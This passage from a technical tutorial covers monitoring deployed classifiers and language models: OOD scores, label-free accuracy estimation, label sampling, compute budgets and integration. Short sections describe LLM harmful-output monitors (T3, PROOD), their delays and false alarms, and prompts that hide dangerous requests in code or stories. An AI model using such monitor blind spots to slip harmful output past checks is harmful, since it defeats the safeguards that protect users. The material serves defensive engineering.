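Tuning the weights on labelled failures barely helped here, giving an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.859 for equal weights. However, the score has to be refitted on new successful runs whenever the agent changes. When Naagarajan and Streif made the airline agent's choices more random, AUROC with the old trusted runs fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and refitting on new ones raised it to 0.814.

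The trusted runs also can't be used to measure misses. The engineer could use them to set false alarms at roughly 10% of good runs, but needed labelled failures to find out that the combined monitor caught 63% of the bad ones.

### A change that no unlabelled data can reveal

Some failures are invisible to every monitor that sees only inputs. Suppose that the inputs keep exactly the same distribution while the correct answers change, which is concept shift in its purest form. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives a short version of the proof that no label-free monitor can react:

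1. Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ be a batch of inputs and $T(X)$ the number that the monitor computes from it. The model is fixed, so its features, logits and predictions are functions of the inputs, and $T$ may use all of them.
2. Let $P$ be the distribution of the batch before the change and $Q$ its distribution afterwards. By assumption, $P(X \in S) = Q(X \in S)$ for every set $S$ of possible batches.
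3. The monitor raises an alarm when $T(X) > c$. Let $S_c$ be the set of batches for which this happens. Then

$$Q(T(X) > c) = Q(X \in S_c) = P(X \in S_c) = P(T(X) > c).$$

The alarm is therefore equally likely before and after the change. This holds for any function $T$, so neither a larger batch nor a better-designed score helps.

Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans a month because its model predicts that the borrowers will repay, and 2% of them default. Then local employers start laying off staff soon after the loans go out. New applicants report the same incomes, jobs and debts as earlier ones, but 8% of approved borrowers now default, so the model's errors on approved loans rise from 200 a month to 800. Because the applications look the same, the distributions of MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance do too. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months will therefore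 raise an alarm in only 5% of the months with more defaults.

According to Solozobov, credit outcomes take 12 to 36 months to become known. A lender that waits even 12 months will have approved 120,000 loans on the new terms, with 9,600 defaults instead of the 2,400 it expected. Missed payments would give some earlier warning, but they are already partial labels.

Solozobov also ran the case on 1.37 million real loans from Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years, while four monitors tracked the applicants' features and the model's outputs. He then flipped up to 25% of the default labels without changing the features, and none of the monitors' readings changed. This result was certain in advance because the monitors don't use the labels. As Solozobov says, the test checks that no label has leaked into the software, but it is not separate evidence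 for the theorem.

Real changes usually affect the inputs as well, but a monitor can react only to the part that shows in the inputs. When Solozobov added noise to three features, the monitors gave identical readings whether or not he also flipped up to 20% of the labels. The monitors also reacted to ordinary economic change. On unaltered data, the measure of feature drift exceeded its threshold in the first year after training, and all four monitors exceeded theirs from 2012 onwards.

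Solozobov suggests addressing the blind spot by running several models and watching for disagreement between them. If the models are fixed, the proof rules this out too, because their disagreement is also a function of the inputs. It could work if one of the models had been retrained on recent outcomes, but those outcomes are labels. The proof does not rule out his other recommendation, a periodic audit on labelled cases.

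### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Operators often want to know how accurate the model is this month more than they want a verdict on each case. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a simple way to estimate this, introduced by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It needs labelled validation data from before deployment, but only unlabelled data afterwards. The engineer picks a confidence score $s$, such as MSP, and finds the cut-off $t$ at which the share of validation cases below it equals the validation error rate:

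$$P_{\mathrm{val}}(s(X) < t) = P_{\mathrm{val}}(\text{prediction wrong})$$

The estimated error rate in deployment is then the share of live cases that score below the same cut-off, $P_{\mathrm{live}}(s(X) < t)$. For example, if the reserve's classifier is wrong on 10% of validation photographs, and 10% of all validation photographs score below 0.62, the cut-off is 0.62. If 18% of this month's photographs score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%.

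The photographs below the cut-off need not be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Treat $t$ as the threshold of a monitor that flags wrong predictions. A correct prediction below $t$ is a false alarm, and a wrong prediction at or above $t$ is a miss. Subtracting the true error rate from the estimate leaves

$$P(s < t) - P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{miss}).$$

The cut-off makes these two errors equal in number on the validation data. ATC assumes that they stay equal in number in deployment, and its estimate is right if they do.

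That balance is easy to upset. Suppose 180 of 1,000 live photographs fall below the cut-off, and 70 of those have the right label. The estimate of 82% is correct if the classifier is also wrong on 70 of the photographs above the cut-off. Now suppose 100 of the photographs above it, all of which the classifier would otherwise have got right, are badgers that it labels as boars with high confidence. There are still 180 photographs below the cut-off, so the estimate stays at 82%, but the true accuracy is 72%. A new lens can make the estimate too low by reducing the network's confidence on deer that it still labels correctly. For the lender, whose inputs have not changed, ATC still estimates an accuracy of 98% on approved loans when the true accuracy is 92%.

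Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid assumptions like this. If nothing is assumed about the classifier, an estimator can work out its accuracy on live data only if the labelled training distribution, the live inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine a single possible relation between inputs and correct answers. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves.

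Imagine a classifier that sees only whether an animal looks small or large, and labels small animals "fox" and large ones "boar". In the training data, half the animals are foxes. Of the foxes, 90% look small, and so do 30% of the boars. Overall, 60% of animals look small and the classifier is wrong on 20%. In deployment, 84% of animals look small. There are at least two explanations:

- Foxes now make up 90% of the animals, and each species looks as it did before. This is label shift, in which only the proportions of the classes change. The error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.
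- A new feeding site attracts small animals of either species. A quarter of the small ones are still boars and an eighth of the large ones are still foxes, so this is covariate shift. The error rate is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%.

The live data are the same in both cases, but the classifier performs better in one and worse in the other. Without labels, an estimator gives the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

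So an estimator's usefulness in practice depends on whether its assumption suits the shifts that a deployment meets. Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier estimators over a range of image and language datasets. It did much worse as a baseline in two papers from 2026. Both propose rival methods, so the researchers had no particular reason to get the best out of ATC, but the gaps are large.

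*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates eight detectors on recordings from a coastal radar in China under different sea conditions. Each detector was trained on one recording and tested on the other 70. When the echoes from the sea (clutter) differed from those in the training recording, a detector could stay confident while making mistakes, and ATC badly underestimated the error rate on recordings where it was high. The paper's new method compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the labelled data. Suppose those data are 20% targets and 80% clutter, and the detector now calls all of 100 echoes clutter with 99% confidence. Its average confidence suggests an error rate of 1%. The new method must match 20 of the 100 outputs to the label "target", with a mismatch of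 0.99 each, and the other 80 to "clutter", with a mismatch of 0.01 each. The average mismatch is 0.206, so the estimated error rate is about 21%.

The 21% estimate is almost exactly right if there really are 20 targets. If the ships have left, the detector is making no mistakes, but the estimate is still 21%. The method replaces ATC's assumption with the assumption that the class proportions have not changed. This was probably fair in the experiment, where two of the targets were steel buoys fixed offshore. It would be a bad assumption for the lender, whose problem is that the proportion of defaulters has changed.

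*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with a system called MetaEvaluator, which describes each shift by three distances between a model's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. A small neural network then learns from many labelled datasets how these distances relate to accuracy. The table gives the typical gap between estimated and true performance in percentage points. The radar figures give equal weight to each band of true error rates, so that the few severe failures count as much as the many mild ones. They come from the version of the method that counts matching costs above a cut-off.

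| Test | ATC | New method | What the new method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 2 classes (Zang and colleagues) | 27.1 | 2.2 | Unchanged class proportions |
| Radar, 5 classes (Zang and colleagues) | 31.8 | 6.2 | Unchanged class proportions |
| Database queries written from plain questions (Pham and colleagues) | 17.7 | 3.7 | Labelled datasets with similar shifts |
| Image classification (Pham and colleagues) | 17.5 | 3.8 | Labelled datasets with similar shifts |

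In MetaEvaluator, only the target data are unlabelled. Even a new model must first run on labelled datasets so that the system can adjust to it. Those labels explain a good part of the advantage over ATC. When Pham and colleagues averaged a model's known accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets, the typical error was about 10 points, already far better than ATC. Since the three distances depend only on the inputs and the model, MetaEvaluator would give the lender the same estimate before and after the layoffs.

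### Labelling a small sample

A few labels from live data remove the need for such assumptions. In a random sample of 200 loans with known outcomes, the lender should see about 4 defaults if the default rate is 2% and about 16 if it is 8%. At a 2% rate, the count would typically vary by only about 2 either way by chance, so 200 labels would be enough to detect a change that even millions of unlabelled applications could not reveal.

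Random sampling gets expensive when errors are rare. With an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labelled cases will contain about two errors, which is too few for a good estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two old methods of getting more out of each label. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Divide the live cases into groups, called strata, for instance by predicted class.
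2. Share out the labelling budget in proportion to the size of each stratum.
3. Within each stratum, draw cases at random, but make the ones that the model seems unsure about more likely to be drawn.
4. Label the drawn cases, and weight each error to undo the uneven odds of drawing it.
5. Average within each stratum, then combine the averages according to the strata's sizes.

With $z = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the estimate is

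$$\hat{\epsilon} = \sum_j w_j \, \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z(x_{jk}) \, \frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})},$$

where $w_j$ is the share of cases in stratum $j$, $n_j$ the number of labels spent there, $p_j$ the chance of drawing a case if all were equally likely, and $q_j$ the chance actually used.

For example, suppose one stratum holds 1,000 photographs labelled "boar", of which 100 are doubtful. A ranger has time to check 20, and the software sets the odds so that half of the draws come from the doubtful group. Each doubtful photograph is then five times as likely to be drawn as under equal odds, so an error there counts as 0.2. If the ranger finds four errors among ten doubtful photographs and none among ten confident ones, the estimated error rate is 4 × 0.2 / 20, or 4%. A single error among the confident photographs would count as 1.8 and add 9 percentage points. Weighted draws therefore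 give an unstable estimate when the scores flag the wrong cases, because a few heavily weighted errors can change it sharply.

The estimate is right on average even when the scores are badly wrong, as long as every case has some chance of being drawn. ATC lacks this protection because it has no live labels to correct it. If a shift makes the model confidently wrong, the sampling estimate becomes less precise but still reflects the errors.

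Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured label savings by relative efficiency, the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the other design. A value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels to reach the same error.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Weighted draws only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
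| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

On the proprietary data, 500 well-chosen labels were as useful as about 3,160 random ones, but on the credit default data they were only as useful as about 710. Combining weighted draws with strata is also less affected by poor scores. On the breast cancer data, weighted draws alone did worse than random sampling, but did better than it once strata were added.

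Combining strata with weighted draws is not always the best design. On a second set of digits, with 80 labels, weighted draws alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size can leave fewer for the strata where most errors occur, and this loss may outweigh the benefit of stratifying. Adaptive methods, which use the first labels to decide where to look next, did better on MNIST, at 10.31, but they need labels to arrive in several rounds. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tried different strata and strengths of weighting, and the table shows selected configurations. An operator has to choose both before seeing any labels, and so may save less than the table suggests.

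All these designs assume that somebody can supply a label on request. A ranger can label 500 photographs in an afternoon, but a lender has to wait to learn whether last month's borrowers will repay, even if careful sampling makes its audit cheaper.

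## The cost of computing a score in real time

A score is useful only if it is ready before the system acts on the prediction. The reserve could score a day's photographs overnight, but a car that brakes for pedestrians has to process each camera frame in a few hundredths of a second. The car's score must be computed in whatever part of that time the model doesn't use.

A score can be cheap by one measure of cost and expensive by another:

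- Added latency is the extra time between an input's arrival and the decision. It has a mean and a worst case.
- Throughput is the number of inputs that the system finishes per second.
- Arithmetic is the number of additions and multiplications, usually counted in billions.
- Memory is the working space that the computation needs while it runs.
- Stored state is whatever the software keeps from one input to the next, such as the class means.

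The average computing time can meet a deadline that some frames miss. Suppose a model and its score take 20 ms on 99 frames out of 100, but 200 ms on the hundredth because another program is using the processor. The mean is 21.8 ms, which is less than the 33.3 ms between frames from the camera. But every 3.3 seconds, a frame is late and delays the frames behind it. An engineer with a hard deadline needs to know the worst case, or at least the time that 99.9% of frames stay below.

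High throughput doesn't guarantee low latency. In *XOOD*, Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022) timed several scores on 10,000 small images, using an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor (GPU) and batches of 128. The plain classifier finished in 1.45 seconds, or about 6,900 images a second. But a camera running at 30 frames a second would take more than four seconds to fill a batch, so the first frame would wait that long before the GPU started on it.

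### What each kind of score adds to a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to logits. ResNet-50, a common image network, takes about 8.2 billion additions and multiplications for a pass over one ImageNet photograph. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts the extra arithmetic and stored state of nine scores on this network.

Scores based on logits add almost no computation. MSP takes about 3,000 operations for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, less than a millionth of the forward pass, and stores nothing.

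The cost of Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on how the engineer writes the code. ResNet-50 has $d = 2048$ features, and the formula multiplies a vector of that length by a $d \times d$ matrix for each of the $C = 1000$ classes. Done literally, this takes about $C d^2$, or 4.2 billion, multiplications, roughly as many as the network itself. Lee and colleagues report an overhead of 113% for MDS++, a version that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. But all the classes share one covariance matrix, so the engineer can find a matrix $W$ with $\Sigma^{-1} = W^{\top} W$ and rewrite the distance as

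$$(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu_c) = \lVert We - W\mu_c \rVert^2.$$

The vectors $W\mu_c$ don't depend on the input, so the software can compute them once and store them. For each new photograph, it computes $We$ once and then takes 1,000 ordinary distances. This requires $d^2 + Cd$ multiplications, or about 6.2 million, which is about 670 times fewer and gives exactly the same score. The overhead falls from about a full pass to about 0.15% of a pass.

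Nearest-neighbour search (KNN) compares the input's features with those of the training examples instead of with class means. Using all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs adds 64% to the arithmetic and requires storing 10.5 GB of features, more than many small devices can hold. Keeping only a random sample reduces both. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept 1%, which would cut the added arithmetic to about 0.6% and the storage to about 105 MB. With that sample, KNN still had the third-best average AUROC of the 13 scores they compared on ResNet-50.

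Some scores use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. ODIN, introduced by Liang and colleagues, runs the network once, computes the gradient in a backward pass, nudges the image in the direction that raises the network's confidence, and runs the network again. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so ODIN adds about 300% to the arithmetic of a single forward pass. It also has to keep every layer's activations in memory until the backward pass has used them. When the size of the nudge is set to zero, as Dadalto and colleagues do, ODIN is only a softmax with rescaled logits and takes about as much computation as MSP.

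An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the score measures how much they disagree. Five networks need five times the arithmetic and weight memory of one. They add little latency if they run in parallel on five GPUs, but running them one after another on a single GPU increases latency from 20 ms to 100 ms.

### Why timings of the same score differ so much

Dadalto and colleagues divided the running time of the model with each score by that of the model alone:

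| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| BiT-S-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.12 |

A year earlier, Berglind and colleagues had found a much larger slowdown. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis scoring raised the time for 10,000 images from 1.45 to 20.25 seconds, a factor of 14. With a DenseNet, the factor was 13.

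The two studies probably ran different procedures under the same name. Berglind and colleagues adapted the code of the 2018 paper that introduced the score. For each of several layers, the method in that paper computes a gradient, slightly alters the image and passes it through the network again, which could easily multiply the running time by ten. But Berglind and colleagues do not list the steps they timed, and they attribute the long running time to matrix multiplication over a large number of features.

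Their own figures cast some doubt on the explanation that those matrix products took most of the extra time. The 2018 method computes a separate distance for each class, so if that were true, going from the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to the 100 of CIFAR-100 should have increased the extra time nearly tenfold. It rose only from 18.8 to 26.6 seconds. If the time grows linearly with the number of classes, about 95% of the extra time on CIFAR-10 went to work that doesn't depend on the number of classes, and about 97% with the DenseNet. Repeated passes through the network would fit this pattern, though two points are weak evidence of linear growth.

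Dadalto and colleagues describe their timing test as running the model live and computing the score from its features, which suggests a single pass. They call the test a "naive benchmark" and do not name the hardware or the batch size. They also do not state which layers they timed for the Mahalanobis score. They used only the last layer before the logits when they measured how well Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs, but the timed version probably used many layers. A last-layer score should add relatively less overhead on ViT-B-16, whose feature vector has 768 numbers against 2,048 for ResNet-50, but the measured overhead was much higher on ViT-B-16. The Mahalanobis ratios also stay within 0.07 of those for the paper's own method, which uses six layers of ResNet-50 and fifteen of ViT-B-16.

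The relative overhead of a score also depends on the speed of the model. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the ResNet-34 took 0.145 ms to process each one. Mahalanobis scoring added 1.9 ms, about 13 times the model's own time. On a model that takes 20 ms, the same 1.9 ms would be an overhead of 9.5%.

Moving data takes time as well as arithmetic, so an operation count alone doesn't show how long a score takes to compute. Berglind and colleagues' method, XOOD, computes its score from only the largest and smallest number entering each activation layer. This takes very little arithmetic, but the software still has to read the network's activations, and the overhead was between 24% and 39%. Lee and colleagues timed only the work after the forward pass, for 20,000 images in batches of 200. An engineer can't safely combine figures from such different protocols. It is more useful to time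 the whole pipeline on the hardware that will run it, with inputs arriving one at a time if they will arrive that way in use.

### Fitting a score into 33 milliseconds

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33.3 ms to process each one. Suppose the model takes 20 ms, which leaves 13.3 ms for the score and everything else. At ResNet-50's ratio of 1.18, the model and the Mahalanobis score take 23.6 ms together, leaving 9.7 ms for reading the camera, making the decision and absorbing delays. Any ratio above 1.67 takes too long. At ViT-B-16's ratio of 2.12, the model and score take 42.4 ms, which is 9.1 ms over the limit even without other delays. If the frames queue up, the system falls another 0.27 seconds behind with every 30 frames. To keep up, it has to drop about one frame in five.

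A second processor can restore the throughput by scoring one frame while the first runs the model on the next. The steps take 20 and 22.4 ms, so both processors keep pace with the camera. However, each score is still ready 42.4 ms after its frame arrives. That delay may be fine for a system that averages over several frames, but a system that has to act on each frame within 33.3 ms would have to act before the score was ready.

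### A cheap score first and a costly one for the doubtful cases

Another way to save time is to compute a cheap score on every input and a costly one only where the cheap score is low. If $T$ is the model's running time, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two scores as fractions of $T$, and $p$ is the share of inputs that get the costly one, the mean time per input is

$$T\,(1 + c_1 + p\,c_2).$$

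With MSP as the faster score, $c_1$ is practically zero. If the slower score takes a full extra pass and the system uses it on 5% of inputs, the mean time per frame rises by 5%, from 20 ms to 21 ms. But each selected frame takes 40 ms, so about three frames every two seconds miss the 33.3 ms deadline. The engineer can set a rule for these frames, such as flagging any whose second score isn't ready in time. The system then meets the deadline, but some of the flagged frames will be false alarms.

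The share $p$ is also likely to rise when the monitor matters most. MSP may be low for 5% of frames on a clear day but for 60% in fog. The mean is then 32 ms, which leaves hardly any slack, and when several doubtful frames come in a row, each finishes further behind schedule than the last. An engineer who tests the system only on ordinary data will see the 21 ms mean and miss these delays.

The slower score also can't catch anything that the faster one fails to select. Suppose 20 of the reserve's 1,000 photographs show badgers, and the slower score would find 18 of them if the software ran it on every photograph. MSP selects the 50 least confident photographs, which include only 12 of the badgers, because the network classifies the other eight as boars with high confidence. If the slower score finds the same share of those 12, it catches about 11. The software does the work of 1,050 passes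 instead of 2,000, but it misses nine badgers instead of two. Selecting more photographs would recover some of them but take more computation. The arrangement works best when the faster score is good at finding suspicious cases, even if it also selects many ordinary ones, and the slower score is good at ruling those out.

### Do costlier scores detect more?

In Lee and colleagues' results, the amount of computation a score requires has little relation to how well it detects OOD images. The table lists six of the nine scores whose computation they counted. The AUROC figures are averages over five OOD datasets, first with clean images and then with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, applied to both ID and OOD images. These figures come from RegNetY-16GF, a larger network than the ResNet-50 used for the computation counts.

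| Score | Extra arithmetic | Stored state | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | under 0.0001% | none | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| DART | 0.02% | 0.04 MB | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| OODD | 32% | 5.3 GB | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| KNN | 64% | 10.5 GB | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| MDS++ | 113% | 25 MB | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| ODIN | 300% | almost none | 81.9% | 80.0% |

OODD stores familiar feature vectors and adds ones that look unfamiliar as they arrive. Although it uses gigabytes of memory, it did no better than MSP on clean images and only slightly better on corrupted ones. ODIN, which needed the most arithmetic, was worse than MSP on clean images but clearly better on corrupted ones. MDS++ was better than MSP on clean images but worse on corrupted ones.

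DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, is both the cheapest after MSP and the best, but it relies on an unusual kind of input. It works on batches:

1. In the first batch, the software splits the images into a high-MSP and a low-MSP group, at the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
2. At several layers it averages the features of each group. This gives an ID prototype $p_I$ and an OOD prototype $p_O$ for each layer.
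3. In each later batch, an image with features $z$ gets the score $1 - \lVert z - p_I \rVert / (\lVert z - p_I \rVert + \lVert z - p_O \rVert)$, averaged over the layers. It is close to 1 near the ID prototype and close to 0 near the OOD one.
4. The software splits the new batch by this score, discards outliers and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the mean of its new group.
5. Every tenth batch, it compares the prototypes with a fresh high-MSP group and swaps them if they seem to have changed places.

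DART computes only two distances per layer for each image, and its stored state for ResNet-50 is 9,680 numbers. It needs no labels or training data, and it updates its prototypes as images arrive, so they can remain useful when the weather changes. The scores that rely on stored training features did badly under corruption, probably because those features no longer matched the images.

The comparison favours DART, however, because half of every batch of 200 images was OOD. The other scores in the table don't need such a mix, and few deployments would provide it. In a test with ResNet-50 and one OOD dataset, DART's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 70.3% when the share of ID images in each batch rose from 50% to 90%. At the reserve, where perhaps 2% of animals are unknown, a batch of 200 would contain about four. Lee and colleagues got 89.2% with 99% ID images by starting with five balanced batches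 and moving the prototypes more slowly, but assembling those batches requires knowing which images are OOD.

DART also replaces computing time with waiting time, since 200 frames take almost seven seconds to arrive. Lee and colleagues tried a version that scores images one at a time after a balanced warm-up of 20 images. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 93.7%, close to the 95.3% for full batches, but on Places it was 68.7%, compared with 96.3% for full batches. They computed the single-image figures over the whole stream and the full-batch figures within each batch, so part of the gap may come from this difference in calculation.

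A score that takes more computation can still be worth using, depending on the model. On CIFAR-100, OODD had a better AUROC than DART, with 91.9% against 89.8% on clean images and 83.6% against 77.7% on corrupted ones. In Dadalto and colleagues' comparison, Mahalanobis distance, which is slower to compute than MSP, did better than MSP on ViT-B-16 (88.2% against 83.1%) but much worse on ResNet-50 (63.5% against 82.8%).

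Whether extra computation improves detection also depends on the kind of OOD input. Berglind and colleagues list results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The Gram method, which compares products of activations throughout the network, took 20 times as long as the plain classifier. It raised AUROC from 89.9% to 99.5% on photographs of house numbers, which are far from the training data, but lowered it from 86.4% to 79.0% on CIFAR-100, whose classes are much closer. XOOD's unsupervised variant, which needs no calibration data, showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 99.7% on house numbers and 80.1% on CIFAR-100.

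### Scoring text while a language model writes it

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a monitor can check the answer before it is complete. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, called T3, to stop harmful output. T3 treats safe text as the familiar distribution and flags text that differs too much from it.

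T3 passes the text through three small encoders, separate models that each turn a text into a vector. For each encoder, it computes four numbers from nearest neighbours. Two describe whether the new text lies inside the neighbourhoods of known safe texts, and inside how many. The other two describe how many safe texts lie in the neighbourhood of the new one. A density model then turns these twelve numbers into a score. It is fitted only to safe examples, about 40,000 in the main experiments. Ganguly and colleagues define the new text's neighbourhood using the other texts under test, so a text's score can change with the batch it is in.

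Ganguly and colleagues connected T3 to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. vLLM generates tokens in worker processes while its main process is mostly idle. T3 collects the partial answers from the main process every 20 tokens and scores them in batches of 32 requests on the same GPU while generation continues. Total running time rose by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

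These percentages measure throughput, not how long a harmful answer runs before T3 stops it. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 0.4 seconds to write 20, and it keeps writing while the check waits for its batch and runs. A user who sees the text as it appears may therefore read a sentence or more of a harmful answer. The overhead is low because T3 uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. The rise from 1.5% to 6% may mean that a busier server has less capacity to spare, and a smaller GPU might have none.

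T3 can also check a finished answer, which took between 60 and 155 ms in batches of up to 64. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, was faster. Llama Guard and MD-Judge, two larger safety models, took over a second and failed on bigger batches. As with images, the slower monitors were not more accurate. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, a T3 monitor set to catch 95% of them raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard and 51.7% for the best rival, a commercial service. But on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests look alike, T3's false alarm rate was above 80%.

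Checking for unusual text does not show whether an answer is correct. One common way to estimate correctness is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree in meaning. If a typical answer has 400 tokens, ten answers take 4,000, which is ten times the generation work of a single answer. Comparing the ten answers in pairs then takes 45 comparisons, usually by another model. The GPU can generate the answers in parallel, so the user may not wait ten times as long, but a server with room for 32 answers at once can then serve only three users at a time instead of 32. The score is also not ready until the longest answer is finished, so it can't be used to stop a bad answer partway.

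A two-stage design reduces this extra computation. For instance, the activation score of Naagarajan and Streif uses numbers the model has already computed, so the server could calculate it for every answer and draw nine more samples only for the most doubtful 5%. That would add about 45% to the generation work instead of 900%. The design would still miss any wrong answer that the activation score rated as normal, even if the model would have contradicted that answer on a second attempt.

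## Fitting a score into an existing system

A cheap and accurate score may still not fit the system that needs it. The reserve might have bought its classifier as a program that returns only a species name, or the supplier might have deleted the training photographs. Before choosing a score, an engineer can check:

1. What does the software have to read: the model's final answer, its probabilities, logits, features, gradients or weights?
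2. What data does the engineer need to fit the score, and what must the software keep while it runs?
3. Does anyone have to retrain the model?
4. Will the model's own predictions change?

An interface that returns only probabilities is enough to compute MSP but not energy, which also depends on the overall level of the logits.

The table answers these questions for the main families of scores. All of them also need some ordinary inputs to set a threshold.

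| Family | What it reads | Data it needs | Retraining | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | None | No | Unchanged |
| Energy | Logits | None | No | Unchanged |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | None with default settings | No | Unchanged |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class means and a covariance matrix | No | Unchanged |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Features of training examples | No | Unchanged |
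| Checks on the input | The input only | Normal ranges, or a separate model of normal inputs | No | Unchanged |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Outputs of repeated passes with random units switched off | None | Only if the network has no dropout layers | Change if the system averages the passes |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several networks | The full training set | Yes | Change if the system averages the networks |
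| Built-in rejection | An extra output of the model | The full training set | Yes | May change |

ODIN alters the input image and ReAct alters the activations, but neither affects the model's accuracy if the system takes its predicted label from an unmodified forward pass.

Built-in rejection means training one network both to classify inputs and to reject some of them. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that joint training can improve performance on a specific task. But any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model, which doesn't suit most teams that build on somebody else's open model. Safety specialists can also work on a separate monitor without changing the classifier.

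### A model that returns only text

Many language models are available only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, so the operator can't compute energy, Mahalanobis distance or any score based on activations. The operator can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or have a separate model judge the text. T3, the monitor for harmful text described earlier, could work here because it uses its own encoders.

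*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) evaluates the prompt and the response together, because a prompt can hide a dangerous request in a code or an innocent story, while the response reveals the content. On three benchmarks, it improved on earlier methods by up to 6.3 points of F1 (from 0.871 to 0.934). F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bad cases caught. The drawback is that the monitor must wait for a response.

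Repeated sampling can catch some false answers that such a monitor would accept, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

The provider can also replace the model without changing the interface. To detect this, an operator could send the same 500 prompts every week and compare the distribution of scores with earlier weeks. A single changed answer is weak evidence of a replacement, because these models often answer the same prompt in different words.

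### A released model without its training data

Sometimes the operator has all of a model's weights but none of its training data. Privacy rules may prevent the developer from sharing medical images, or a company may want to keep its data from competitors. In *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (2021), Begon and Geurts asked how well a score can work when the operator has no in-distribution or out-of-distribution examples and may not retrain the model. They call this the sample-free setting.

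MSP and ODIN with default settings already qualify. Begon and Geurts added scores that use information left in the network by training. One compares the direction of the feature vector $u$ with that of the weight vector $w_k$ of the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{ANG}(x) = 1 - \frac{w_k^{\top} u}{\lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

It is close to 0 when the two point the same way, which is what training encourages for familiar images.

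Another group of scores uses the batch normalization layers found in many image networks. These layers standardize each channel of activations with a mean and a standard deviation that are estimated during training and stored with the weights. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If its activations average 3 on a new image, the standardized average is (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2, while a familiar image should give about 0. The DMS score squares this standardized average for every channel and averages the squares.

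Since no single score worked everywhere, Begon and Geurts also summed 14 scores. The scores have very different scales, so each must first be standardized with a mean and standard deviation, which would normally come from familiar images. They used images of random noise instead, which anyone can generate. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last row, included for reference, is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, which the setting doesn't allow.

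| Score | Random noise | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.3% | 91.9% | 87.1% |
| ANG | 91.8% | 93.4% | 88.4% |
| DMS | 100.0% | 80.3% | 34.2% |
| Sum of 14 scores | 97.8% | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Supervised reference | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.8% |

DMS detects noise perfectly but does worse than chance on Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs resemble the training data much more than noise does. The sum had the best average rank of the sample-free scores in five of nine combinations of network and training data, and was at most two ranks behind the best in the other four. On the hard images, however, it beat MSP by less than two points.

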